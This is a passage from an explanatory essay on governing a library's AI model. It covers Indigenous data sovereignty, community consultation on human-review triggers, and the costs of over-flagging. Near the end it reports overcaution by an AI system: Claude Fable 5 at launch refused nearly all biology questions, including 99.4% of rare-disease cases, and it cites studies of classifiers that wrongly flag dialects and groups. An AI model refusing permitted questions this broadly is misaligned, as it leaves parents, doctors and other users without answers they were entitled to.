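### Which of these bind anyone in law?

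CARE and OCAP have no legal force of their own, but they can gain it through a contract, such as a data-sharing agreement, or through a First Nation's own laws. The First Nations Information Governance Centre reports that some First Nations have passed privacy laws. It also states that no law or concept in Western society recognises a community's rights in its information, but Queensland shows that this is a little too strong.

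New Zealand's agencies don't have to follow the Māori Data Governance Model. Kukutai and colleagues warned that it could become mere "voluntary guidance" without real authority behind it, and they suggested audits, procurement conditions and new legislation. Two years later, according to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), Te Kāhui Raraunga was urging agencies to adopt a further framework on AI, which implies that they were free not to. The country's Privacy Act protects identifiable individuals and doesn't make consent the default basis for collecting their data. But the government accepts in its guidance that the Crown has a wider responsibility to care for *taonga*, or treasures, under the Treaty of Waitangi, its 1840 agreement with Māori chiefs, and says that Māori regard data as a taonga.

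The UN Declaration isn't a treaty, so it doesn't bind states directly. According to the Department of Justice Canada (2020), Canada endorsed it without qualification in 2016 and promised to implement it. A 2021 act requires the federal government to make Canadian law consistent with the Declaration, but it doesn't place that duty on companies that run chatbots.

The State Library of Queensland's *Use of Generative AI Principles* (2024) acknowledges that the state's Human Rights Act 2019 requires the library to act compatibly with human rights and properly consider them in its decisions. Those rights include the cultural rights of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. The act applies to public bodies, so a private company using the same AI assistant generally wouldn't have the same duty. Most deployers will therefore follow data sovereignty principles by choice, or because a partner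 or funder insists.

### What may enter a prompt

An assistant that answers from a collection usually uses retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. Under the standard set by Kukutai and colleagues, retrieval is already a use of the data, so it needs consent. The singer's agreement to be recorded decades ago isn't enough, because consent to one use doesn't extend to another. Kirikowhai Mikaere of Te Kāhui Raraunga told RNZ that people had provided data without really giving permission for its use in AI.

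A reviewer's approval before release can't count as *prior* consent, because the software has already put the transcript into the prompt by the time she reads the draft. The nation has to agree to the process first, and the reviewer then applies the agreed terms to each draft.

Kukutai and colleagues recommend flags that show which uses people have agreed to and that stay attached when someone combines datasets. Retrieval makes this more important because the software splits long documents into short passages. If the flag is attached only to the document, the software can return a paragraph from a restricted transcript with no sign that it is restricted.

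The library can often keep the catalogue entry searchable while leaving the transcript out, so people can still discover that the song exists. It should show the entry to the nation first, since even a title can reveal too much.

The model's location also matters. Kukutai and colleagues prefer to keep Māori data in New Zealand where practicable, and they point out that cloud companies process data as well as store it. A transcript sent to a model overseas has left the country, even if the supplier deletes it immediately.

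None of this affects what the model learned in training. If the song's words were on a website the developer collected, the model may produce them without retrieving anything, so the library also needs rules for the model's answers.

### Which subjects need permission

The official definitions of Indigenous data are too broad to serve as triggers for passing a topic to a human. Carroll and colleagues include information about Indigenous lands and resources, and about non-Indigenous people who live in Indigenous communities. A library that sought permission for all such information would have to hold even questions about hiking trails for approval. The principles don't require this. Kukutai and colleagues state that their framework doesn't stop non-Māori from using Māori data, but makes the conditions for using it explicit.

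The United Nations (2026) published an article in September that suggests a more useful division. Its authors argue that some knowledge needs protection, some should circulate only under a community's protocols, and some shouldn't be in digital form at all. If the library had reached an agreement with the nation, its rules might look like this:

| Request | What the library does |
|---|---|
| When is the nation's cultural centre open? | Answers directly |
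| How have historians criticised the collector who recorded the song? | Answers directly, with sources |
| Does the archive have songs from this nation? | Answers from the catalogue details that the nation has agreed to show |
| What does the song mean? | Holds the draft for a community reviewer |
| What are the words of a restricted verse? | Drafts nothing and gives the contact details of the nation's office |
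| Can you write a new funeral song in this nation's style? | Drafts nothing and gives the same contact details |

The nation could also write its own explanation of the song and let the assistant quote it word for word, with credit. The library would then have no draft to review, and visitors would know whose account they were reading.

### Who may give permission

*CARE Directs Us Home*, a 2025 communiqué from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which hosts the CARE principles, gives priority to rules that communities have made for themselves, such as the Karuk Tribe's policy on collaborative research and the Sámi principles on ownership and access. CARE is the minimum standard for all Indigenous data, and a community without its own rules can use it as a framework for developing them. The library, like any deployer, should therefore ask the nation whether it has a policy before relying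 on CARE.

Who can give consent depends on the material. A funeral song may belong to one family or clan, and then neither a national Indigenous organisation nor a library employee from the same nation can consent for them. Kukutai and colleagues want agencies to have a clear process for identifying rights-holders, and they regard consent as an ongoing negotiation. For example, consent may need renewing when the person who gave it dies. The library should record who agreed, to what and for how long, and be able to remove the song from the index if those who agreed change their minds.

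The UN article calls for Indigenous people to be decision-makers and not just "consultees" or "validators", with seats on the bodies that set standards, audit systems and decide which kinds of AI are acceptable. It gives its authors' views rather than UN policy, and its practical examples are language projects, not review schemes. Its distinction still exposes a weakness in the plan to hire a community reviewer, because she is only a validator if library staff choose the categories and she just approves or rejects drafts. To make the nation a decision-maker, the library would have to involve it before the design is finished and let it withdraw a subject from the assistant or refuse the project altogether.

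### What the assistant shouldn't generate at all

Human review can't make every answer acceptable. Suppose only people who have been through a certain ceremony may know one verse of the song. If the assistant drafts an explanation of the verse and puts it in the queue, it has already disclosed the verse to the reviewer, who may belong to the nation but not have been through the ceremony. It has probably also disclosed the verse to anyone who can read the library's logs.

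Review can't fix imitation either. A newly generated "traditional" funeral song may contain no factual errors, and editing can't make it come from the nation. The National Library of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence Framework* acknowledges First Nations Australians' concerns about generated content that mimics Indigenous knowledge without cultural authority. If the nation commissions such a text, it has given permission, and the request belongs in a different row of the table.

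For these subjects, unlike the warfarin question, the library's classifier has to check the question before the model drafts anything, and the visitor should get a fixed message with a referral. If the draft answer to an innocent question contains restricted material, the software should delete the draft instead of queueing it, and log only the fact that it did so.

A trigger that precisely lists secret subjects gives some of the secrets away. The nation may prefer a broad description, such as all verses from one type of ceremony, even though it will block some harmless questions.

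### Te Papa's guidelines

New Zealand's national museum, Te Papa (2025), issued AI guidelines for its staff that August. The guidelines define Māori data as any digital or digitised information relating to Māori people, culture or knowledge, and treat it as a *taonga* (treasure). They describe sharing Māori information publicly without approval from *whānau*, *hapū* or *iwi* (families, sub-tribes or tribes) as a major risk for the museum. Doing so would go against its principle of Mana Taonga, which gives Māori communities a say in how the museum treats their treasures.

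A separate rule requires a qualified human to review anything that AI creates or changes. The reviewer must know the subject well, for example as a curator or language expert, and understand the museum's style, ethics and cultural protocols.

An AI-written description can satisfy the guidelines' review rule and still be an example of the major risk they describe. Suppose a curator uses AI to describe a newly digitised carving. The draft stays "pending" until she or a colleague confirms its accuracy, tone and cultural sensitivity, and the published record then states that Te Papa has verified the text. She can do all of this without contacting the iwi that the carving comes from. Her knowledge of the protocols qualifies her to judge the text, but she still doesn't have the iwi's approval.

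The guidelines tell staff to involve the museum's Iwi Partnerships team early, but otherwise leave a lot to judgement. The part on Māori data is mostly questions to consider, such as whether Māori control how others use their data. The guidelines have no list of subjects that always need approval and no rule for what to do when an iwi doesn't reply. In one example, staff use image-labelling software after making sure that the pictures don't include taonga "or other sensitive cultural material", a phrase that the guidelines don't define. The approved tools include the free version of ChatGPT, which by default may use people's chats for training. Staff who use public tools must "consider" how to handle data about Māori, but the guidelines don't clearly forbid them from entering it.

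Another example is a museum's website chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, ticket prices and collection highlights. Staff audit its logs each week, which is sensible for ticket prices. But a collection highlight may well be a taonga. If the chatbot gives an explanation of it that no iwi approved, visitors could see that explanation days before anyone at the museum does.

Failure to comply with Te Papa's *AI Governance Policy* may breach the museum's code of conduct, but it would be hard to prove that someone had failed to consider a question. The museum could solve most of this problem by adding a field to each record for the name of the whānau, hapū or iwi that approved the text, and by blocking publication while the field is empty.

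The National Library of Australia is more open about what it doesn't know. It recognises First Nations peoples as the authorities over their cultural property, but admits that past collecting practices have left their rights without proper documentation in most of its collection. It expects that AI could help find such material, which could make consultation harder by adding more items to ask about. Its human review covers the building, deployment and operation of each AI system, but not necessarily each text. Te Papa therefore has the stricter rule for individual texts, but a library with poor records would learn more from the Australian document.

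### Objections to a permission rule

Much of this knowledge is already public. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance applies CARE even to data that others have already collected, since otherwise the first person to publish without permission would settle the matter for ever. This gives the assistant a reason to withhold the words of the funeral song even if an anthropologist printed them in 1920. The reason is good if the worry is misuse or loss of context, because a chatbot spreads the words further and without the surrounding book. It is weaker if the worry is secrecy, which the library can't restore. A fair compromise is for the assistant to tell visitors that the book exists and where to find it, but not to summarise the ceremony.

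The State Library of Queensland allows staff to share collection data with generative tools only if the data is already public. This rule is easy to apply and protects unpublished recordings, but it would allow staff to share the 1920 book. The library also promises to consider First Nations data sovereignty carefully, which gives it a reason to withhold the book anyway.

Families in the same community may also disagree about whether the song should be widely known or kept private. OCAP lets each First Nation interpret it in its own way, but that doesn't settle a dispute within a nation. The library shouldn't pick the more convenient side. It should withhold the explanation while the dispute lasts, because the nation can still release it later but can't take it back once it has been shared. This default should apply only to ceremonial or otherwise restricted material. If it covered everything,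 a faction in power could stop the assistant from mentioning its critics.

The most serious objection to a permission rule is that it may restrict scholarship and criticism. An article that accuses a tribal company of mismanagement is "about Māori" under either New Zealand definition. If that were enough to require approval, the people being criticized could veto the AI system's answer.

Kukutai and colleagues criticise a 1996 paper by Gould that used census data to rank the 16 largest iwi by social and economic measures. Gould speculated that one iwi came first because of its long contact with Europeans, and described another as living in "sullen and resentful isolation". Kukutai and colleagues are right that this was spurious. But a rule that let the iwi block Gould's paper could also have let them block a careful paper with unwelcome findings.

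Mikaere responds to this kind of worry by saying that Māori data sovereignty is "really not about restriction". The National Library of Australia has a principle against censoring items in its collection. Neither assurance is enough without a narrow rule for when the library should ask permission. It should ask before reproducing, explaining or imitating restricted material, but never before discussing a people's history, politics or conduct. Even then, a scholar comparing funeral songs will get less from the assistant than she would like, and may have to ask the nation herself. This is a real drawback, but it's easier to justify for a chatbot than it would be for the whole archive.

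A deployer can't identify every rights-holder, and Kukutai and colleagues don't expect it to. They ask an agency collecting new Māori data to get the explicit support of at least one collective rights-holder, such as an iwi. A library could borrow this standard for its assistant, although "at least one" might tempt it to seek out the group most likely to agree. It can reduce that risk by recording why it approached a particular group and asking that group who else to contact.

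Some recordings may be labelled only "funeral song, 1931". If the library doesn't know whom to ask for permission to explain a song, the assistant should confirm that the recording exists, give the details on the label and invite anyone who recognises the song to contact the archive. The library shouldn't wait until it has traced the owners of its whole collection. It can start with the recordings that visitors ask about most.

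## How can affected communities help choose the categories?

A deployer can run the cost test only on categories that someone has already thought of. The people a bad answer would hurt are the most likely to think of the missing ones, so the library needs a way to ask them. It must also decide beforehand how far their answers bind it. For the nation's restricted knowledge, it needs consent, which an opinion poll can't supply. Tenants, carers and recent migrants don't have the same authority over a subject, but they often know about harms the staff have never seen.

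### Five models

| Model | Who takes part | What they decide | Must the deployer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Hundreds or thousands of people, answering separately | Which rules or answers they prefer | No |
| Advisory panel | A few people whom the deployer appoints | What to say about the deployer's drafts | No |
| Deliberative assembly | Dozens of people, often chosen by lot, who hear evidence and discuss it | Joint recommendations | Only if it promised to |
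| Co-design workshop | A small group of affected people | Examples, designs and draft definitions | No |
| Standing community board with a veto | Members whom the community chooses | Whether the assistant may handle certain subjects | Yes, on those subjects |

An advisory panel can have a lot of influence under one library director and none under the next. An assembly suits questions where the burden falls on everyone, such as how long visitors should wait for a safer answer, but it's an expensive way to settle a few triggers. Only the board lets a community make the decisions. It also requires the most from its members, who have to keep attending for years.

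Most published participation exercises in AI are surveys or small workshops that companies and academics ran to shape how models behave in general. Exercises in which a community named the topics an assistant should pass to a person are hard to find. The existing ones are still useful as trials of the methods.

### What a survey of a thousand people can settle

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 US adults to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals, which left 275 statements. The researchers then turned the most widely supported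 ones into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model learns to follow in training.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A model trained on it showed less social bias than an otherwise identical model trained on the staff version, and did about as well in language and maths. That model was only an experiment, but Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. For a newer constitution, the company used something closer to an advisory panel. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped with it.

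OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

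OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals and, in an internal review, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the guidelines on political content changed. OpenAI admits that it never asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It seems to want to continue, since its *Our approach to the Model Spec* mentions further investment in this kind of public feedback.

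Both surveys affected real products a little, and in both cases the company chose what to adopt. A library that copied them to choose its triggers would face further problems. In the 2023 exercise, the statement closest to a category was "AI should not give advice". Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* lists it among the statements that failed because overall agreement was low. Few people want an assistant that gives no advice at all. They might well have supported "AI should not tell people how to fill in an asylum form", but someone would have had to propose that statement first.

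The organisers also removed proposals that couldn't be carried out just by changing the AI's constitution, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". They might have removed "pass questions about funeral songs to a person" for the same reason, because it requires staff and a queue. The library would need to tell its moderators to keep that kind of proposal.

These consultations also limited who could take part. After a pilot produced confused answers, the organisers of the 2023 survey admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. OpenAI's participants had to read English. These were sensible ways to get usable answers, but at the library they would exclude an elder who has never used a chatbot and knows more about the song than anyone else. The survey company's tools also couldn't balance the 2023 sample by race, and Huang and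 colleagues chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, so readers can't tell from the published analysis whether a minority wanted something that the majority didn't.

### Small groups and concrete examples

Small groups are better at finding categories because participants can explain what is wrong with an answer. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, held eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States. Each group consisted entirely of women, or of Latino, African American or Southeast Asian participants. Participants rated sample conversations with a chatbot and then discussed them for 90 minutes. The researchers turned their comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules were faithful to the comments.

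In one sample, a user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot says the user would probably be eligible. When the user mentions five years as a software engineer, it says they no longer count as underprivileged. One participant thought the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't tell and sent the user "somewhere that can better assess [their] situation". Another worried that the reply would put someone off higher education altogether. Participants also doubted that a chatbot could give good career advice without understanding a person's circumstances, especially those of a minority.

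This is almost a category trigger. It identifies an act (telling someone whether they qualify), a harm and a better place to send the question. An informal guess about somebody's scholarship isn't clearly on either AI company's list of areas for human review, and a librarian asked to name sensitive subjects probably wouldn't have thought of it either.

Bergman and colleagues also asked the first focus group from each community what was missing from the samples, and used the answers to prepare the samples for the second. Of these exercises, this came closest to letting a community add its own topics. But the topics were for a discussion of harmful speech, and the participants didn't write the rules. The researchers don't report that any product adopted the rules, and they leave open whether such rules prevent more harm than a developer's own. However, about 21% of the entries in their classification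 of the community rules concerned impartiality, compared with none for the published rules behind Claude and Meta's Llama 2.

A more recent workshop dealt directly with when to involve a human. For *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues (2026) spent two days with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic or Latino adults aged 18–24. The participants tried ChatGPT on problems such as parental pressure and social anxiety. The researchers presented their own list of problematic AI behaviour only on the second day, to avoid steering the participants. The library could easily do the same.

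One participant asked for help with grief. The chatbot listed exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy and switched to crisis resources and referrals only several messages later. Participants wanted the chatbot to state its limits at the start. Another participant objected to the advice to open up to a friend, because it "assumes a culture where mental health is easy to talk about". A deployer that writes a single referral message for everyone could make the same assumption.

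The workshop participants never agreed on when a chatbot should hand a conversation to a human. One argued that it should still give some care to people who can't get treatment or don't want it, for example because they have no insurance or live with an abusive family. Another, with some support, wanted it to avoid long conversations about mental health and direct people to human care as soon as possible. These two positions can't sensibly be averaged, but narrower definitions might help, since people who disagree about exam stress may agree about a visitor who mentions suicide.

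Abstract questions also got poor answers. When the researchers asked about requests that a chatbot should resist, one participant didn't know what to ask it, and another thought it would object only to something illegal.

### A procedure for the library

The library could begin by using complaints and the staff's experience to list who would be hurt if the assistant were wrong. State Library Victoria, in Australia, has set aside 12 months to develop its approach to AI. Tiquia's *Slowing down, opening discussion and imagining futures* describes workshops and interviews with staff, to be followed by trials of possible policies with staff, peers and "potentially" the public. Starting with staff makes sense because they know where the service already fails. But communities that join at the end can only comment on categories others have chosen, so the library should involve them before it has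 a draft.

The library then has to find people to ask, and those who agree may not be typical. Jeon and colleagues recruited through earlier youth programmes, community organisations and word of mouth, which probably favours people who are already well connected. The nation can choose its own representatives. Migrants in the town have no body that can do this for them, so the library might approach two or three unconnected organisations and some individuals who belong to none of them. Its records should attribute the views it hears to, for example, "six people from two organisations" rather than to "migrants".

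The library should ask each group for examples. The question "Has anyone ever given you or your family wrong information that caused trouble?" will produce more of them than "Which topics are sensitive?" The library can also show people ten of the assistant's drafts and ask which ones they would have stopped.

Sharing examples can be risky for a community. In *Indigenous Futures in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Cardona-Rivera, Alladin and colleagues describe a "paradox of participation" in which a people loses control of the knowledge it shares with an AI system, but leaves the system's biases in place if it stays away. They write about training data, but a workshop on triggers has a milder version of the problem, because the nation could reveal restricted knowledge by explaining what is restricted. The library should let the nation keep its own notes and should never paste the nation's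 examples into the assistant.

The consultation should also ask communities which topics they don't want held for a human. *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence* (Sapignoli and Hudson, 2026) mentions a group at New Zealand's 2025 national festival of Māori performing arts that used ChatGPT to compose part of a haka about AI and then refined it. A cautious outsider might have blocked that request on the group's behalf.

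Staff can then turn the examples into draft definitions. The scholarship example might become "telling a visitor that they do or don't qualify for a grant, benefit or course". The people who gave the examples should check the wording, which is the step OpenAI missed. A community may prefer to write the definition itself. Sapignoli and Hudson describe a team led by Angie Abdilla, a Palawa scholar from Australia, that translated Aboriginal cultural protocols into standards and "rules as code".

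The next step is to try the definitions on real questions, after removing names and other personal details. A random sample would include too few questions on a rare subject. Only 50 of the library's 10,000 daily questions name an Indigenous people, so a random 200 would include about one such question. If the library draws all 200 from questions that name an Indigenous people, about 16 should concern translation or protocol.

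Suppose the nation's representatives think a person should handle 16 of the 200 questions. Under the definition "questions about ceremonies", the library would hold 30 questions for a person, including only 10 of the 16. Most of the other 20 are about when public events start. The group rewrites the definition as "explaining, translating, performing or imitating ceremonial material", which covers 18 questions, including 14 of the 16. The two it misses are about what to say to a family in mourning. The group can add condolences to the definition or let the assistant answer those questions. This tests only the wording, so the software will need its own test once it is running.

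Where people still disagree, the library should record who wanted the category, who objected and why. A bare list would hide that half the participants thought the mental health trigger was too broad, and whoever revised the list next would have to repeat the argument.

The group also has to agree who will review the flagged drafts, since even a good definition achieves little if the wrong person reads them. The nation should name the reviewer and a substitute, and say what happens when both are away. Finally, each category needs a date for revision, perhaps six months after it starts and then once a year.

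### Paying people and not wearing them out

Bergman and colleagues paid participants $150 for a half-hour survey and a 90-minute discussion, while Jeon and colleagues paid $180 for two days. The first rate is a much better model for a deployer that will profit from the advice, or at least avoid trouble because of it. At that rate of $75 an hour, four groups of six people meeting twice for two hours would cost the library $7,200. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, the library's medication trigger costs that much in pharmacists' time every two and a half days. The community reviewer has a continuing job and should get a regular wage.

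People can tire of being consulted even when they are paid. A nation with a few hundred members may get the same questions from the university, the museum and several government departments, and the same five people may have to answer them all. The library can read what the nation has already published before it asks for a meeting, and share the results with neighbouring institutions if the nation agrees. Short sessions also help, and Bergman and colleagues kept theirs to 90 minutes partly to avoid tiring people. Reporting back probably matters even more, because people are reluctant to attend a second workshop if they never heard what came of the first.

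### How to combine the answers

Suppose the library surveys 1,000 visitors, 20 of whom belong to the nation, about three possible categories. The first category is explanations of the nation's ceremonial songs, and 18 of the 20 members want a person to review these explanations. Of the other 980 visitors, 300 agree and most of the rest have no opinion. The table uses illustrative figures to show what happens under three rules.

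| Proposed category | Support in the nation | Support among all visitors | Majority rule | Two thirds of any affected group | Veto over a group's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of the nation's ceremonial songs | 90% | 32% | Not listed | Listed | The nation decides |
| Advice on medication | 80% | 75% | Listed | Listed | Doesn't apply |
| Criticism of the nation's council | 70% | 10% | Not listed | Listed | Doesn't apply |

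Majority rule keeps funeral songs off the list even though hardly anyone objects to including them. Most visitors will never ask about one, so they have no reason to vote for the category, and the 20 people who care are too few to win the vote.

Huang and colleagues used group-aware consensus to guard against majority rule. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement's score was the estimated probability that a member of the first group would agree with it, multiplied by the same probability for the second group. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. A large group couldn't push through a statement that the other group firmly opposed, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is a little unfair in describing the process as a kind of rule by the majority.

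Although the measure protects a group from rules it dislikes, it doesn't help the group add a rule that nobody else needs. Even if the software treated the nation as a separate group, the songs would score 0.90 × 0.31, or about 0.28. In practice it probably wouldn't, because it sorts people by their votes on everything, and 20 people scattered among 1,000 are unlikely to form a cluster. Adding groups makes it even harder for a rule to pass. With four groups, 85% support in each gives a score of only 0.52. The measure is a reasonable way to find principles that nearly everyone can accept, but the library needs to find triggers that may matter to only one small group.

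A threshold for any affected group solves that problem, and Bergman and colleagues did something similar when they kept rules that only one community had raised. The last row of the table shows its weakness. The nation's members may sincerely want the library to hold criticism of their council, just as landlords might want it to hold advice on tenants' rights. In a consulted group of six, two thirds is four people, who may all be friends of the council.

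The veto avoids this by covering only the group's own restricted knowledge. The nation can stop the assistant from explaining its songs, but it can't use the veto to suppress criticism or control what the assistant says about another people. People will argue over where the boundary lies, so the library and the nation should write it down early and agree on an outsider to settle disputes. The veto can't be the only rule, because medication and scholarships aren't any group's private knowledge.

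The best arrangement is probably a mixture. The nation decides about its own restricted knowledge. For everything else, two thirds of any affected group can require the library to consider a category, apply the cost test and the human rights questions, and publish its decision with reasons. The scholarship trigger would probably pass. The ban on unreviewed criticism should fail because it restricts far more than it protects. A simple majority is fair for questions that affect all visitors in much the same way, such as whether to wait ten minutes for a checked answer or get an unchecked one immediately.

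These rules have no effect if the library can ignore the result. A deployer can hold a workshop, publicize it and then launch the list it had already written. Sapignoli and Hudson warn that Indigenous people can be included in AI and still depend on other people's infrastructure. The library should therefore announce before the first meeting which decisions are open and which will bind it, and put the nation's veto in a written agreement. Participants should be free to publish their own account of the process.

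A library that does all this may end up with a list that only grows, because every group can add a category and no manager wants to tell a group that its category is being removed. Merging similar categories helps. Three of the communities in Bergman and colleagues' study separately objected to chatbots that make assumptions about users, and the researchers combined their complaints into one rule. Each category should also lapse on its revision date unless someone makes the case for keeping it, since every extra trigger uses reviewers' time. Categories that the law or the supplier requires should not lapse, and those that protect the nation's restricted knowledge should stay until the nation agrees to remove them.

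## What does flagging too much cost?

Almost every trigger also flags questions that don't belong to it. One category from the consultation covers telling a visitor whether they qualify for a grant, benefit or course. Suppose 50 of the library's 10,000 daily questions belong to it, and the classifier has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate (illustrative, like all the library's figures below). It flags 45 of the 50 true cases and about 498 of the other 9,950 questions, so precision is about 8%. If each flagged question takes staff six minutes, the queue takes about 54 staff hours a day, or nearly seven people working full time, compared with five hours for the 50 true cases alone.

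With a false positive rate of 0.5%, the classifier would flag only about 50 outside questions. Precision would be about 47%, and the queue would take about 9.5 hours to review.

### Why rare categories fill the queue

As with the medication trigger, precision is low because true cases are rare, with 199 outside questions for every true one. The classifier flags 90% of true cases and 5% of outside questions, making it 18 times as likely to flag a true case, so the queue contains about 11 outside questions for every true case. A classifier with a 0.5% false positive rate would be 180 times as likely to flag a true case, and its queue would be split almost evenly. Better recall would hardly help, since precision would still be only about 9% if the first classifier caught all 50 true cases.

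False flags also add up across the list. Ten triggers that each wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless questions could together hold almost 500 of them a day, though each trigger would look fine when tested alone.

Over-flagging begins when all these reviews cost more than they prevent. At 8% precision, even the medication trigger would fail the cost test.

### The costs that fall on visitors

Staff time is the only cost of over-flagging that appears in the library's budget. The other burdens fall on visitors, and most of the visitors affected asked nothing that needed review.

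Delay grows quickly once more questions arrive than the staff can review. Two full-time reviewers can clear 160 questions a day, but 543 arrive, so the backlog grows by 383 a day. After five days, about 1,900 questions are waiting. Roughly 160 of them are true cases, including one from a visitor whose grant application closes on Friday. The trigger is meant to help people like her, but the false flags keep reviewers from reaching her question.

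Some visitors give up. If one in five does, about 100 harmless questions and 9 true cases go unanswered each day. Those 9 people may well ask a general chatbot that has no reviewer, which would leave them no safer than if the library had never listed the category.

The loss of privacy is easy to overlook because people don't complain about staff reading their conversations if they don't know it happens. People who ask about benefits often type in their income or immigration status. At 498 false flags a day, library staff would read about 180,000 conversations a year that they had no need to see. Visitors who find out may stop asking questions.

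To protect visitors' privacy, the library can show the reviewer only the flagged message and the draft. That is enough for many questions, but some can't be judged without the rest of the conversation. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from a stranger grooming a child or from a brother planning a surprise present. Only the surrounding conversation shows which it is. They acknowledge that a system that reads more context also exposes more ordinary private speech to analysis. The library should at least tell visitors, before they type, that a person may read what they write.

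### A biology trigger with a wide margin

Finally, flagging too much keeps visitors from getting useful answers. Anthropic in effect ran a large trial of this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, though its trigger sent them to a weaker model instead of a person. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company feared the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and preferred using a crude classifier to delaying the whole model by weeks or months.

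More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to the weaker model, according to the launch figures quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one outside tester, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in medicine. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions from MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Three other models together correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, so most of those questions weren't hard. Fable 5 also refused 99.4% of 1,122 rare-disease cases. The few it answered were almost all adult autoimmune diseases, and it refused nearly every inherited metabolic disorder of infancy. When it did answer,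 it was generally at least as accurate as the other models. None of the 1,945 items it refused across all the tests went to the weaker model, so the researchers got no answer to them.

The harm fell on parents and doctors dealing with those metabolic disorders, and an average over all sessions would never have shown it. Anthropic has since narrowed this trigger and released newer models, so the figures describe only the launch period. They are still the clearest available warning against judging a trigger by the share of all traffic it stops.

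### Whose harmless questions get flagged

Early research on toxicity classifiers, which label abusive text, showed that false positives affect some groups more than others. Dixon and colleagues found in 2018 that classifiers can wrongly treat words naming a group as signs of toxicity when abusive training examples often mention that group. The next year, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The problem came partly from the human labelling, since people were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them its likely dialect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of Twitter data.

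Some of these errors were fixable. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) describes a classifier trained to ignore signs of dialect. It wrongly flagged far fewer posts while still catching nearly as much hate speech.

Some current systems still wrongly flag some dialects more often than others. *How AI Fails* (2025) found a higher false positive rate for African American English at nearly every threshold, so moving the threshold wouldn't have removed the gap. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested image generators' filters in five English dialects. One filter, PromptGuard, blocked 43.6% of harmless prompts in African American English, 23 percentage points more than in Standard American English. Typos that altered the text by a similar amount didn't account for the difference. Another safeguard showed almost no difference between the two dialects, so the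 problem is avoidable.

Deployers should be particularly careful about flagging "angry" or "distressed" users. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), the best emotion classifiers wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in African American English than in other American English, and one based on GPT-4o-mini missed joy about four times as often.

The evidence on identity is more mixed than the early work suggests. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guardrail models, which screen prompts and answers for harm, on sentences from the web. All three flagged mentions of transgender people more often than those of cisgender people (68.3% against 43.6% for Qwen3Guard), and mentions of women more often than those of men. In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged.

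These rates come from sentences that at least one cruder filter had already flagged, so they are far higher than ordinary text would produce. The sentences about different groups also differed in content. The most dramatic result was that Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of Central American mentions, probably because nearly all of those sentences contained a sexual term. A blocklist of sexual vocabulary matched 99.3% of them.

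Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoided that problem by giving four current models identical sentences in which only the group's name changed. The gaps in false positives largely vanished. Those that remained in the full test came from reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups. The models showed a clearer bias in the hate they missed. Two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. A current model is therefore less likely to flag a harmless question just because it names a group, but it may still misread how members of that group talk among themselves.

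Differences between languages are larger. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that builds safety systems, tested five open systems on hateful statements that contain no hateful words and on harmless sentences that resemble hate. In English, the systems flagged between 26% and 61% of the harmless sentences. In Hindi written in Latin script, a keyword list flagged none of the harmless sentences, but it also missed all of the hate because its Hindi words were in another script. A deployer that reports only false positives could overlook this failure and conclude that its system works best for these users.

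All of these tests use difficult or unusual text, so a library shouldn't use their false-flag rates to plan staffing. If 200 of its 10,000 daily questions resemble a trigger category but don't belong to it, and the classifier flags 40% of them, the library gets 80 false flags a day, or 0.8% of all questions. The tests do show why it should count false flags separately by language and dialect.

### Needless refusal

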